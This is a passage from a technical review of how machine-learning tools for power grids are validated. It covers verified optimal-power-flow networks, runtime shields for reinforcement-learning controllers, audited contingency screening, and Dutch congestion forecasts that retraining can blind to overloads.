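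A more basic problem is that the voltage network's predicted state does not quite match the actual demand. On the 793-bus grid, total demand in the predicted state was off by 1.3%, slightly more than the 1% the researchers consider acceptable. The average mismatch at individual loads was about 15%, and verification in training had increased it from about 10%. Very short lines make this worse, because a 1% voltage error on them can correspond to a current error of about 50 units.

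Customers will draw the power they need whatever the neural network predicts, so the real currents will differ from the ones in the proof. Even the zero for the 57-bus grid applies only to the predicted currents. An operator would have to run a power flow calculation with the real demand to check whether a line would be overloaded.

The power network avoids this mismatch because it includes such a calculation. It is still 40 to 140 times faster than the conventional solver, though the voltage network is 6,780 to 60,397 times faster than that solver. But the power network's line currents have no proven limit, and in the 300-bus tests its worst line violation rose from 1.20 to 1.77 when the researchers added verification to its training.

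Verification moderately increases training time, from 19.9 to 28.3 hours for the 793-bus voltage network and from 1.39 to 1.55 hours for the 57-bus one.

This still appears to be the largest AC grid for which anyone has proved such limits over a wide range of demand. The AC problems in the 2026 verification competition are narrower. The task in each is to determine whether small changes around one load pattern that has a feasible solution can cause a violation larger than a stated amount.

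### What a proof leaves open

A proof covers only the inputs in its range. The ranges in both studies stop at 100% of nominal load, so they exclude the heavy loads under which learned methods can become much less accurate. Software can easily detect a load outside the range and switch to a conventional solver, but an operator who does this on every high-demand day loses the network's speed when it may be most useful.

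The range can also be too wide. If every load can vary separately, it includes combinations that will never occur, such as maximum demand in one suburb and minimum demand in the next, and the worst case may be one of these. The method of Venzke and colleagues allows linear restrictions on the range, so an operator could limit how far neighbouring loads can differ. The proof would then cover fewer inputs but give a more relevant worst-case figure.

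A proof also assumes a particular network of lines. When a line is out of service, power takes different routes and the proof no longer applies. An operator would need up to 186 more proofs to cover the loss of any single line on the 118-bus grid, which has 186 lines. A proof based on the DC approximation does not cover voltage problems, and even an AC proof will be wrong if the grid model contains an incorrect line rating.

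Verifying the network does not protect against a wrong forecast. PJM's forecast for the first evening of Elliott was about 9,000 MW too low, and a perfectly verified network given that forecast would have produced a sound schedule for the wrong demand. Widening the input range to include the actual demand would not solve this, because it would only prove that the network produces a good schedule for each level of demand it is given. The operator needs one schedule that still works when demand differs from the forecast, which robust scheduling with an uncertainty set provides.

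Verifiers can also make mistakes. In the main part of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems and gave one wrong or unsupported answer, while NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. Vibecheck, which came second, gave none, although its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding tool. Ladner and colleagues hope the competition will eventually require tools to output proofs that a separate program could check. They also point out that many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round. An operator can allow for rounding by proving a slightly stricter limit than it needs.

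### Checking or repairing each answer

An operator that can check each schedule before using it may not need to prove anything about every possible input. Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2025), in *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch*, argue that verification in advance takes a lot of computation and gives overly pessimistic results. They instead check the cost of each schedule, using the DC approximation.

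One network predicts a schedule, and a second predicts prices for power and line capacity. The software uses these prices to calculate a lower bound on the cost of any valid schedule. If the predicted schedule costs $101,500 and the lower bound is $100,000, the schedule is at most 1.5% more expensive than the optimum. With a tolerance of 2%, the software accepts it. If the gap is larger than the tolerance, a conventional solver calculates the schedule from scratch.

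The test covered 240,000 demand patterns for a 9,241-bus model of the European grid. The conventional solver needed 711 seconds on 24 processors. The combined method was about 1,100 times faster with a 2% tolerance, which means almost no cases went to the solver. It was about 900 times faster with a 1% tolerance, but only 64 to 82 times faster with a 0.5% tolerance.

The certificate does not rule out overloads, because the test only counts them as an extra cost. Suppose a schedule costs $1 million and each megawatt of overload adds a penalty of $1,500. A 2% tolerance then allows $20,000 in penalties, or an overload of about 13 MW. But the software already calculates every line flow, so an operator could reject any schedule with an overload.

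Before this check, the software repairs the balance between supply and demand. If demand is 100 GW, the plants' total predicted output is 90 GW and their combined maximum is 140 GW, the missing 10 GW is a fifth of the 50 GW still available. Every plant then moves a fifth of the way from its predicted output to its maximum. *Optimization Learning* (Van Hentenryck, 2025) recommends building repairs like this into the model so that its answers are feasible by design. This repair keeps every plant within its limits but can still overload a line.

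Repairs that respect all the AC limits take more computation. *A hard-constrained NN learning framework for rapidly restoring AC-OPF from DC-OPF* (2026) builds an optimisation step into its model, whose schedules met every AC constraint in tests on grids of 118 and 9,241 buses. A competing model that relied on penalties during training came within 0.11% of the optimal cost but still had minor violations. Liu and colleagues similarly found in their comparison that, under heavy load, feasibility came mainly from corrections made after the prediction, and that these corrections added to the computing time.

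It would help to know in advance how large a repair to a network's output might have to be. *Quantifying the Worst-Case Projection Error in DC-OPF Proxy Neural Networks* (Tekeler, 2026) treats this as a verification problem, but solves it exactly only for grids of 3 and 14 buses.

Checking a schedule with the full AC equations just before an operator uses it gives stronger evidence than the limits proved so far. The check uses the actual demand input and the lines currently in service, and it works for a neural network of any size. Verification in advance is more useful when there is no time to check each answer, or when engineers want to find a neural network's weak points before using it.

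Checking each answer also makes the total computing time harder to predict. The network's schedules may fail the check more often in unusual conditions, so the conventional solver could have to handle many cases during a storm, when the operator has the least time to wait. The 240,000 test cases included high demand but no failures of lines or plants. An operator would need to measure how often schedules fail the check in such conditions, and whether the solver can finish those cases before the next decision is due.

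## Learned controllers and outage screening: checks during operation

Checking each output before use matters even more for a learned controller than for a learned schedule, because each action the controller takes changes the conditions it faces next. In benchmark tests, controllers penalized during training for breaking limits broke fewer of them, but still broke some. Researchers therefore also place a separate check between the controller and the grid. This check needs an accurate grid model, enough computing time and a safe alternative action.

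### Why past data cannot fully test a controller

An operator can test a load forecast by replaying last winter's data, because the forecast had no effect on the weather and very little on demand. A controller is harder to test this way because its actions change the grid. Suppose a line was close to its limit at 14:00 last Tuesday, and the operator turned down a gas plant. The log shows the flows that followed, but not the flows that would have resulted if a learned controller had rerouted the power through another substation. The grid would then have been in a different state by 15:00, so the rest of Tuesday's log would not be a fair test either. Testers need a simulator to estimate what would have happened, and any errors in the simulator weaken the evidence.

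Most learned grid controllers use reinforcement learning. The software tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its way of choosing actions to increase

r<sub>0</sub> + γr<sub>1</sub> + γ²r<sub>2</sub> + …

on average, where r<sub>t</sub> is the reward at step t and γ is a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.9 and five-minute steps, a reward two hours away has only 8% of the weight of an immediate one.

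Small risks also add up over many decisions. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 8,064 decisions in four weeks. If each decision had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a collapse, the chance of at least one collapse would be 1 − 0.9999<sup>8064</sup>, or 55%. For a 99% chance of avoiding a collapse, the risk per decision would have to be about 1 in 800,000.

*Learning to control in power systems* (Dobbe, Hidalgo-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) is an early account of the risks of learned control. It applies four problems from AI safety research to the grid, with one case study on frequency regulation and one on controlling a distribution system, the lower-voltage network that delivers power to customers. It also offers guidelines for making safety part of the design from the start.

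Experiments on real equipment are hard to do safely in both settings, because frequency can fall within seconds and a bad action in a distribution system can push customers' voltage outside its limits. Su, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* that a controller learning by trial and error often tries unsafe actions.

Later researchers built safeguards into the controllers themselves. *A Critical Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Techniques in Smart Grid Applications* (2024) lists several for frequency regulation, including one based on a control barrier function, which limits how quickly the system can approach a boundary. Suppose frequency must stay above 59.5 Hz and the margin may shrink by at most half in each step. At 59.7 Hz the margin is 0.2 Hz, so the controller may take only actions that keep the next value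 at 59.6 Hz or higher.

### Penalties for breaking limits

A common way to train a controller to respect limits is to maximise

J − Σ λ<sub>i</sub>(C<sub>i</sub> − τ<sub>i</sub>),

where J is the expected reward, C<sub>i</sub> is the expected total of violations of type i, and τ<sub>i</sub> is the total allowed. Training raises the penalty λ<sub>i</sub> while violations exceed the allowed total and lowers it towards zero otherwise. Because C<sub>i</sub> is an average over many simulated runs, a controller can satisfy the constraint and still have a few very bad days.

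*PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared controllers with and without such penalties. The controllers scheduled 54 generators on a simulated 118-bus grid for a day, in half-hour steps. The table shows the share of evaluations in which they overloaded lines or held too little reserve.

| Training | Cost per day | Reserve shortfalls | Overloads | Overloads, line ratings cut to 85% | Overloads, demand 15% higher |
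|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost only | £1.58 million | 7% | 36% | 49% | 41% |
| Cost and penalties | £3.50 million | 0% | 6% | 16% | 9% |

The cost-only controller looks far better than the one trained with penalties if judged only by its reward, but it overloaded lines six times as often. The penalties removed the reserve shortfalls, even under stress, but not the overloads. They also made the controller 21% more expensive than a simple rule that starts the cheapest plants first until capacity exceeds demand by 5%, though that rule ignores line limits.

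### RL2Grid and its successor

Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) developed *RL2Grid*, a broader benchmark, with grid operators. It uses Grid2Op, a simulator from the French operator RTE. The controller must keep a grid running for a month in five-minute steps, despite maintenance and, on some grids, sudden line failures.

The benchmark has 39 tasks. In 32 of them, the controller changes the grid's topology by switching lines or moving equipment between the two buses of a substation. These actions cost almost nothing, but a single substation can have over 65,000 configurations. In the other seven tasks, the controller changes the output of generators and batteries.

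Each topology task also has two constrained versions, 64 in all. One forbids unmet demand and islands, which are parts of the grid cut off from the rest. The other limits the total number of line overloads and resulting disconnections over the whole run.

The main score is survival, the share of the run completed before the grid collapses. On the 14-bus grid, the best standard algorithm, PPO, kept the grid running for 74% of the month on average. Adding a rule to act only when a line exceeded 95% of its capacity raised this to 99%. On the 36-bus and 118-bus grids, no reported combination of algorithm and rule kept the grid running for more than 29% of the run.

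Marchesini and colleagues tested a constrained version of PPO on the 14-bus grid. It controlled the grid poorly and often exceeded the limits, with worse overloads than the unconstrained controllers. The researchers suspect that the constraints made it harder for the controller to learn anything useful.

Its successor, *MARL2GRID-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026), divides the grid into zones, each with its own controller. The table gives average survival on two years of test data.

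| Controller | 14 buses, topology | 118 buses, generator and battery output |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 18% | 29% |
| One controller (PPO) | 38% | 67% |
| Several controllers (MAPPO) | 79% | 58% |
| Several, constraint on unmet demand and islands | 19% | – |
| Several, constraint on overloads | 4% | – |

The constrained controllers came closer to meeting their limits than those of 2025. But they survived only about as long as a grid left alone when the constraint was on unmet demand and islands, and for far less time when it was on overloads. Their violation counts may also understate how often they overload the grid. The count of overloads stops when the grid collapses, so a controller that fails on the second day has little time to exceed a monthly limit. A tester should report violations per day of operation alongside survival.

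The rule of leaving the grid alone unless a line nears its limit had greatly helped the single controller, but it cut survival with several controllers to about 20% on the 14-bus grid. Marchesini and colleagues explain that the rule gave the controllers fewer chances to learn to coordinate. A safeguard that works with one controller therefore needs to be tested again with another.

These benchmarks used standard algorithms with limited training, so they are weak evidence of how well the best possible controllers would perform. But they are easier than real operation in some ways, because they use synthetic data and do not explicitly require the grid to meet the N-1 criterion.

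Simulating enough runs also takes a lot of computation. A tester needs about 3,000 runs without a collapse to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs end in one. The experiments for the 2026 benchmark took about 120,000 processor hours. PowerZooJax runs its simulations on a graphics processor, which made training 8 to 780 times faster, depending on the task.

### Shielding

A shield is trusted software that checks each of a learned controller's actions before it reaches the grid. The shield has to handle only the current state, whereas proving in advance that the controller is safe would require covering every state it might encounter.

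Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested a shield in Grid2Op. It works as follows.

1. The controller proposes an action.
2. The shield simulates the action one step ahead and predicts the load on every line.
3. If no line exceeds its limit, the shield lets the action through.
4. Otherwise, it searches a short list of corrective actions, such as disconnecting a line or making a cautious change in generation. It picks a safe one that differs as little as possible from the proposal.

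On a 14-bus grid without forced outages, the controller survived an average of 164 of 200 steps without the shield and 188 with it. The shield also lowered average peak line loading from 92% to 89% of capacity. A controller that chose randomly among actions that passed a safety check survived only 102 steps.

Malik describes the shield as a guarantee that does not depend on the controller's quality. These results don't support that claim, because some shielded runs still ended early and random actions did much worse. In a harder test with forced line outages, the full system, which adds a higher-level planner, survived all 200 steps in each of 20 episodes. If those episodes were independent, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence).

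One weakness is that the shield checks only one step ahead. Suppose a line will be overloaded by 20 MW from 18:00 to 20:00 unless a full 40 MWh battery relieves it. At 16:00 the controller starts selling 20 MWh from the battery because the price is high. The shield finds no overload in the next five minutes, so it approves every step of the sale. At 19:00 the battery is empty, and it is too late to start a slow power plant.

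A stronger shield keeps the grid inside an invariant set, which is a set of states S that the controller can always remain in. For every state s in S, there must be an action a such that

f(s, a, w) is in S for every disturbance w in a stated range,

where f gives the next state. The shield rejects any action that could take the grid out of S. In the example, it would block the sale unless the battery could recharge by 18:00. The 2024 review lists a frequency controller that uses related set-based methods to guarantee safety without solving an optimisation problem at every step. For a large grid, finding a useful set S is much harder, because the number of possible states grows rapidly with the number of lines, plants and batteries.

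### What a shield needs

The accuracy of the shield's prediction depends on its grid model and on changes in demand and wind over the next few minutes. Malik's formula for the check omits these changes and normally accepts loadings of up to 100%. If the predicted loading is 99% and the actual flow is 2% higher than predicted, the line reaches 101%. A cutoff of 95% would prevent this overload but would also reject more actions that are useful. A small margin cannot compensate for a model that shows an open switch as closed.

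*Empowering Safe Reinforcement Learning in Power System Control with CommonPower* describes a toolbox that automatically generates shields from a symbolic model of the power system. Generating them automatically should reduce programming mistakes, but an error in the model will carry over to the shield. The toolbox also lets users test how forecast accuracy affects a controller.

The shield also has to finish before the decision is due. A check of the N-1 criterion simulates the loss of each line in turn. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) reports that this takes about 3 seconds for some 268 outages on a 300-bus grid. At that rate, checking 50 possible actions one after another would take two and a half minutes, half of a five-minute step, and checking 65,000 would take more than two days. An automatic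 signal that changes every four seconds, like MISO's, leaves time for only one such check.

Finally, the shield needs a safe fallback for when it rejects an action. Doing nothing can lead to collapse, as it did in the 2026 benchmark, where grids left alone lasted only 18% to 29% of the run on average. Disconnecting an overloaded line shifts its power to other lines, which may then overload too. In a severe emergency, no action may meet every limit. The shield must then either pick the least harmful one or leave the decision to the human operator, who needs enough warning to make it.

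The number of rejected actions is useful for monitoring. Malik treats frequent rejections as a sign that the controller has not learned to respect the limits. A sudden increase could also mean that the grid has changed since training.

Before giving a controller any authority, an operator can run it in shadow mode, where it proposes actions from live data but does not carry them out. Marchesini and colleagues recommend this along with simulation and safety filters. Shadow mode tests the software with real measurements, including missing and late ones. But the operator's actions still determine the next state, so shadow mode, like a test on past data, does not show how the grid would respond to the controller's actions.

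### Why 99% accuracy may not be enough

A fast screening model can shorten the N-1 check by picking out the outages that need a full calculation. Its accuracy is a poor measure of whether this is safe. Suppose 10 of a grid's 1,000 possible outages would overload a line. A screen that labels every outage safe is 99% accurate but misses all 10 dangerous ones. A screen that flags all 10 dangerous outages and 10 safe ones is also 99% accurate, but its mistakes only add 10 full calculations.

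The operator therefore needs to know what share of the dangerous outages a screen catches, which is 0% for the first screen and 100% for the second. The size of each overload also matters, because one missed outage could set off a chain of failures.

### Screening with a random audit

Manoharan's method decides which outages to skip and uses a random audit to limit the risk. The screen in the study is a standard linear estimate of line flows, with no machine learning, but the method would work in the same way with a learned one. For each operating point (one setting of generation, demand and topology), the software takes these steps:

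1. It gives every outage a score, the worst overload that the linear estimate predicts.
2. It picks a random sample of outages, without regard to their scores, and runs a full AC power flow calculation for each.
3. It tries higher and higher cutoffs. For each one, it uses the audited outages below the cutoff to calculate an upper confidence limit on the share of dangerous outages there. It stops at the first cutoff where this limit exceeds the allowed share, and keeps the one before.
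4. It runs the full calculation for every outage above the chosen cutoff and skips the rest, apart from those already audited.

Suppose the allowed share is 15%, the required confidence is 90%, and 2 of the 40 audited outages below a cutoff are dangerous. The observed share is 5% and its upper limit is about 13%, so the software accepts the cutoff. If the next cutoff adds one audited outage and that outage is dangerous, the share becomes 3 of 41, and the search stops because the upper limit rises above 15%.

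The method can make an unsafe choice only if it accepts the first cutoff whose true share exceeds 15%. The chance of this is at most 10%, however many cutoffs it tries. This bound holds even if the scores are inaccurate or the current operating point is unlike past ones, because the proof relies only on the randomness in the operator's choice of sample.

A 90% guarantee that less than 15% of the outages below the cutoff are dangerous requires auditing at least 15 of them at random, even if all 15 prove safe. If 15% or more were dangerous, the probability that 15 random ones would all be safe would be at most 0.85<sup>15</sup>, or about 9%. The minimum rises to 45 for a 5% limit and 230 for a 1% limit. Manoharan also lets the software choose among eight audit sizes after seeing results, which raises the minimum for a 15% limit from 15 to 27.

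The table shows results for a 15% allowed share at 90% confidence.

| Grid | Outages per operating point | Dangerous, all outages | Dangerous, unchecked outages | Full calculations needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 118 buses | 173 | 63% | 1.2% | 71% |
| 300 buses | about 268 | 4% | 0.5% | 25% |
| 1,354 buses | about 1,749 | 34% | 0.3% | 47% or 23% |

(Manoharan gives both figures for the largest grid. The overall claim of 29% to 75% fewer calculations fits the 47%.)

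The guarantee limits the share of skipped outages that are dangerous, which is different from the share of dangerous outages that the method skips. On the 300-bus grid, only 4% of outages were dangerous, so an operator could have skipped every outage and stayed within the 15% limit on average. The method did much better than the guarantee required because its scores ranked the outages well. Based on the figures in the table, it left about one of the 11 dangerous outages unchecked at a typical operating point.

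The savings shrink quickly as the limit tightens. At a 5% limit, the 118-bus grid needed every calculation. At 1%, the 300-bus grid did too, and the largest grid still needed 76% of them. Manoharan presents the method as a way to manage a risk budget, not as a replacement for a full check where the rules require one. An operator can also choose to always check the outages with the worst consequences.

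The 90% confidence applies to each operating point separately. With 288 five-minute decisions a day, the guarantee would allow about 29 to exceed the limit. For 90% confidence across a whole day, the operator would need at least 62 audited outages below the cutoff instead of 27. Manoharan found no breach of the 15% limit in nearly 400,000 simulated audits of single operating points, which is better than the guarantee requires.

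### When a controller changes the conditions

A new controller can take the grid into states where the old screen works badly. Manoharan tested several screens on the 1,354-bus grid under such a shift, again with a 15% limit.

| Screen | Dangerous, unchecked outages | Full calculations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Skip outages that the linear estimate calls safe | 33.5% | 1% |
| The same, with a 10% safety margin | 33.6% | 1% |
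| Cutoff calibrated on past data | 67.1% | 0% |
| Check the highest scores, as many as the audited method checks | 6.8% | 47% |
| Random audit | 1.1% | 47% |

A safety margin made no difference because the linear estimate was wrong with high confidence. In heavily loaded conditions on this grid, it predicted no overload for 97% of a group of outages that all caused one. Safe and dangerous outages therefore had the same score, so an adaptive cutoff, which uses the idea behind adaptive conformal inference, could not bring the dangerous share below about 50%.

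At 1.1%, the audited method stayed well within its 15% limit, but it still left about ten dangerous outages unchecked at each operating point. The limit would have allowed more than 130.

In another test, on a heavily loaded 300-bus grid, a controller that minimised cost without considering outages raised the share of outages that were dangerous from 30% to 61%. A cutoff calibrated under the previous operator let through 16.6%, slightly over the limit. The audited method reduced this share to 4.3% but needed 84% of the full calculations, so most of the computational saving disappeared when the screen became less reliable. The controller was a conventional optimiser, and Manoharan leaves a test with a trained controller to future work.

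The method also covers only line overloads, not voltage limits or outages that split the grid. Those outages were about 5% of the line outages on the 300-bus grid. Counting them as dangerous did not push the result over the limit, but an operator would need a separate check for them.

### From a model to the real grid

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, distinguish an abstract guarantee, which applies to a model, from an operational guarantee, which applies to the real system. They studied 104 papers on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment, and connect the two kinds of guarantee as follows:

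abstract guarantee + true assumptions ⇒ operational guarantee.

A shield's abstract guarantee might be that no action it approves overloads a line in the simulator at the next step. The operator wants this to hold for the real lines too, which requires several assumptions. The table lists some of them, with evidence an operator could collect.

| Assumption | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The model has the right line ratings and connections | Predicted and measured flows compared after each action |
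| Demand and wind stay within the allowed margin until the next step | Prediction errors sorted by weather |
| Measurements are correct and arrive on time | Tests with missing, late and false readings |
| The check finishes before the decision is due | Computing times on the most heavily loaded days |
| A safe fallback exists | Simulations that start from stressed states |

If an assumption is false, the proof is no longer evidence that the grid is safe, though it may still be. Manoharan's random audit removes the need to assume that future conditions resemble past ones, but it still relies on the AC model being right. A wrong line rating would therefore cause errors in both the audit and the screen.

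Papers often leave such assumptions unstated. Li and colleagues found that 54% of the stated assumptions concerned the model, and only 8.5% concerned sensors or the software that interprets their data. Few were specific to neural networks, even though such networks are common in these systems. The survey covers only what papers state, so it doesn't measure how often the assumptions fail in use.

Li and colleagues also found that many safety guarantees hold only from certain starting states. A shield might be safe if it takes over with every line in service and the batteries half full, but have no safe action left if it takes over an hour into a storm. An operator who plans to switch a controller off in emergencies therefore needs to test the conditions for switching it back on.

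## Dutch congestion forecasts: validating a model that is retrained and acted upon

Congestion forecasts in the Netherlands, like learned controllers, change the data that testers later use to judge them. The grid operator asks flexible customers to use less power whenever a forecast shows an overload. If customers comply, the overload never appears in the meter readings, and a model retrained on those readings may stop predicting overloads. GridData, a European research project, is drafting a framework for validating forecasts like these, whose models and data keep changing.

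### Forecasting overloads at Alliander

Alliander distributes electricity and gas in about a third of the Netherlands, according to *OpenSTEF* (Ruiter, 2024), a talk by an Alliander employee. Much of the Dutch grid has no room for new connections, and thousands of customers are waiting. *The Value of Open Source Short-term Energy Forecasting* (LF Energy, 2025) describes how Alliander connects some of them under flexible contracts and reduces their use when the grid is busy. To do this, Alliander needs to know one or two days ahead in which hours a cable or transformer would be overloaded.

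Alliander makes these forecasts for thousands of grid locations with OpenSTEF, an open-source package that it develops with other companies (LF Energy's *OpenSTEF*). Kok, van den Brom and colleagues (2026) describe a typical model in *A Test and Validation Framework for Grid Data Analytics*. The model predicts the next day's load at one location in 15-minute steps. They trained it on three months of measured load, about ten weather variables, typical customer profiles and electricity prices.

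A single location is harder to forecast than a region because it has fewer customers whose variations can average out. OpenSTEF's *Intro to Energy Forecasting* shows a solar park near Rotterdam that switched between full output and zero several times a day in sunny weather.

### How successful action hides overloads

In this example, a transformer has a limit of 10 MW, and its load rises by 1 MW for every 5°C drop in temperature. The operator has an accurate forecast and cuts the load to 9.5 MW whenever it would exceed 10 MW. The last column shows the predictions from a straight line that the operator then fits to the measured loads.

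| Temperature | Load without action | Measured load | Retrained linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10°C | 8 MW | 8 MW | 8.50 MW |
| 5°C | 9 MW | 9 MW | 8.85 MW |
| 0°C | 10 MW | 10 MW | 9.20 MW |
| −5°C | 11 MW | 9.5 MW | 9.55 MW |
| −10°C | 12 MW | 9.5 MW | 9.90 MW |

The retrained model no longer predicts an overload at any of these temperatures. If the operator trusts it the next time the temperature is −10°C, the transformer will carry 12 MW. Kok and colleagues warn that a model may miss overloads in this way until they start happening, possibly causing heavy damage to equipment.

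OpenSTEF's *Metalearning* explains that a model built from decision trees also cannot predict values outside the range of its training data, because it predicts a constant for each group of similar cases. In the example, it could never predict more than 10 MW. With a three-month training window, any overloads measured before the operator began to act would drop out of the data within three months.

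Past actions can also affect forecasts through the model's inputs. OpenSTEF's linear model uses the load from a week earlier, so a cut in load last Tuesday lowers the forecast for this Tuesday, even if the training data are correct. *On autoregressive deep learning models for day-ahead wind power forecasting* (Meisenbacher, Dado and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem for wind turbines that operators shut down to relieve the grid. A model that uses recent output may forecast further shutdowns, but the operator wants to know how much power the turbines could produce if left running.

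*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) analyses retraining when predictions change outcomes. In the simplest version of the model, repeated retraining settles only if each extra megawatt in the forecast changes the outcome by less than a megawatt. The model can be applied to a run of days at −10°C, with retraining on the latest day alone. A forecast of 12 MW leads to a 2 MW cut, so the measured load is 10 MW. The next forecast is therefore 10 MW, nobody acts, and the load returns to 12 MW. The forecasts alternate indefinitely, with an overload every other day.

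If customers deliver only half of each cut, the forecast and the measured load both settle at 11.33 MW, so the forecast has no measured error. But the transformer is overloaded every day, and the forecast is 0.67 MW below what the load would be without action. Training on months of data would dampen the swings, but the measured load would still be the wrong target to predict.

### Estimating the load had nobody acted

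Kok and colleagues' remedy is to correct the training data to show the load that would have occurred without the action. At −10°C, the operator would add the 2.5 MW reduction to the measured 9.5 MW, giving 12 MW. Past loads used as inputs and the data used to score the forecast need the same correction.

The size of the cut is easy to establish for a battery that followed a recorded instruction. For a factory or a group of households, someone has to estimate what they would have used without the request. *A Generalized Synthetic Control Method for Baseline Estimation in Demand Response Services* (Sievers and Roozbehani, 2026) compares ways of making this estimate for 50 homes with simulated batteries. Methods that used only a home's own history had mean squared errors of 0.72 to 0.92. The paper's method, which combines the current use of similar homes that received no request and adds recent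 values from all of them, had an error of 0.08.

Even with this method, the error for the worst home was 20 times that for the best. A large transformer may have no close equivalent, and its neighbours may receive a similar request on the same cold evening. Sievers and Roozbehani point out that once the action begins, any recent values of the customer's own load must also be estimated, because measured values would include the cut and distort the estimate of what would have happened without it.

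The corrected load is therefore less certain than a meter reading. If the meter has a standard uncertainty of 0.1 MW and the estimated cut has one of 0.5 MW, the corrected load of 12 MW has an uncertainty of √(0.1² + 0.5²), or 0.51 MW. The added uncertainty affects the hours when overloads are a risk. An operator could train on several plausible values for each corrected peak, so that the forecast's range reflects this uncertainty.

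Bias is a bigger danger than random error. *Do wind and solar curtail at negative electricity prices* (2026), a German study, estimates how much output owners held back by subtracting actual generation from an estimate of potential generation, so any error in the estimated potential counts as output held back. Similarly, an operator who always overestimates customers' cuts would train the model to predict overloads that would not have happened.

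Deleting the affected hours makes the estimate unnecessary. Bruninx and colleagues did this for Belgian offshore wind farms. The owners' own shutdowns were unrecorded, so as a rough substitute the researchers removed the lowest 5% of outputs at each wind speed. This works for wind because many windy hours without shutdowns remain. For congestion, it would delete every overload that the operator prevented. In the example, a straight line fitted to the three remaining rows would correctly predict 12 MW at −10°C, but a tree-based model would still predict no more than 10 MW. The line is right only because the example's load rises steadily, whereas demand rose more steeply in the severe cold of Winter Storm Elliott.

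Any correction requires a record of what the operator did and why. *Introducing machine learning for power system operation support* (2017) used data from the French operator RTE that did not label the purpose of each switching action. The researchers had to simulate the grid without each action to find out which actions had prevented a problem. Logging the reason at the time would take much less work.

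### The GridData framework

GridData began in June 2025 and covers five tasks, including congestion forecasting and early detection of equipment faults. Kok and colleagues, from the Dutch metrology institute VSL, TU Delft and Alliander, published a first outline of its framework. The table sorts the outline's ten elements into four groups.

| Group | Elements | Example for a congestion forecast |
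|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Data quality; similarity to the training data; preparation of training data; simulated reference data | Add past cuts back to the measured load |
| Model | Explainability; worst-case performance and robustness | Check whether a slightly different wind forecast removes a predicted overload |
| Outputs | Choice of predicted quantity and scores; detailed historical tests; uncertainty analysis | Report errors by type of location, season and weather |
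| Software | Development process | Keep every version, log faults and run automatic tests |

The inputs include simulated data because their true distribution is known. A tester can generate a daily load cycle with random noise and check whether the model recovers the correct 95% quantile. This check is impossible with real data, which contain only one outcome for each moment. But simulated data are simpler than real loads, so passing the check is only a minimum requirement.

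The model group includes methods that estimate how much each input contributed to a forecast. Heavy reliance on a physically irrelevant input is a warning sign. The search for worst cases resembles the verification of optimal power flow networks, though the draft calls for only a search, not a proof.

For the outputs, testers first have to decide what the forecast should predict. An operator mainly wants to know whether to act, when and by how much, but a model can score well on overloads alone and still be poor at predicting load in general. For example, a model that always predicted an overload would never miss one. Kok and colleagues therefore also consider the error in the load itself, the full probability distribution, and how serious missed overloads are compared with unnecessary cuts.

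### Why one test cannot validate a retrained model

A conventional test suits a fixed algorithm, such as one that calculates how fast frequency is changing from a voltage signal. A laboratory can compare the algorithm's results with reference values, and the algorithm will give the same results next year. A congestion model that passes such a test may be replaced by a retrained version within a week.

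By default, OpenSTEF trains a new model when the current one is more than seven days old, according to its source code (OpenSTEF, 2025). At 1,000 locations this could produce about 52,000 models a year, far too many for people to review. The software therefore compares the old and new models automatically using R², the share of the variation in load that a model explains. It divides the old model's score by 1.2 to favour the new one, so a new model with an R² of 0.75 can replace an old one with 0.90. The new model has a further advantage because the comparison also uses data it was trained on.

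In the transformer example, this check would select the wrong model. The original model correctly predicts the load that would occur without action, but its R² against the measured loads is −2.7, worse than always predicting the average. The retrained model misses both overloads but scores 0.53, so it replaces the original. The adaptive recalibration tested on Texas data would have the same problem if it counted misses against the measured load.

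Validation therefore has to cover the whole procedure of preparing data, retraining and choosing a model. OpenSTEF's testing tool can replay this procedure on past data, for example with weekly retraining and a forecast every six hours, using only data that had arrived by each simulated moment (OpenSTEF's *BEAM*). This is much better than testing one model, but the replay also needs corrected loads. Otherwise, models that have learned to ignore overloads will score well. An operator could also keep a fixed set of days with known overloads and reject any new model that fails to predict those overloads.

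Retraining less often would reduce the number of models to check. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) found that this often did not reduce accuracy and made forecasts more stable. Each model in that study was trained on many series at once, while Alliander trains a separate model for each location, so the result may not apply to Alliander. A model can also become outdated quickly when demand changes abruptly, as happened during the French lockdown of 2020.

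### Monitoring inputs and distribution shift

Between retrainings, the operator needs to know whether current inputs still resemble the training data. Kok and colleagues give the example of a forecast wind speed higher than any in that data. Wind farms might then produce a great deal of power or shut down for safety, and the model has no basis for predicting which.

A simple monitor checks whether each input is within its past range. It would catch the unprecedented wind speed but could miss an unusual combination, such as strong sun with very low temperatures. It would also miss a change in how load responds to the inputs, for example after a new solar park connects, because the weather data would look the same. The operator therefore also has to track forecast errors, using corrected loads.

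Even an improvement in the data can cause a shift. Suppose the transformer's temperature data have always read 2°C too high, and the model has compensated because it was trained on those readings. If the weather provider then fixes the bias, a true 0°C appears as 0°C instead of 2°C, and the model forecasts load for a colder day. At 0.2 MW per degree, the forecast becomes 0.4 MW too high. If the readings had been 2°C too low, the fix would make the forecast 0.4 MW too low, which could hide an overload. The operator should correct the historical data and retrain the model before switching to the new readings, or keep the old bias in the model's inputs until then.

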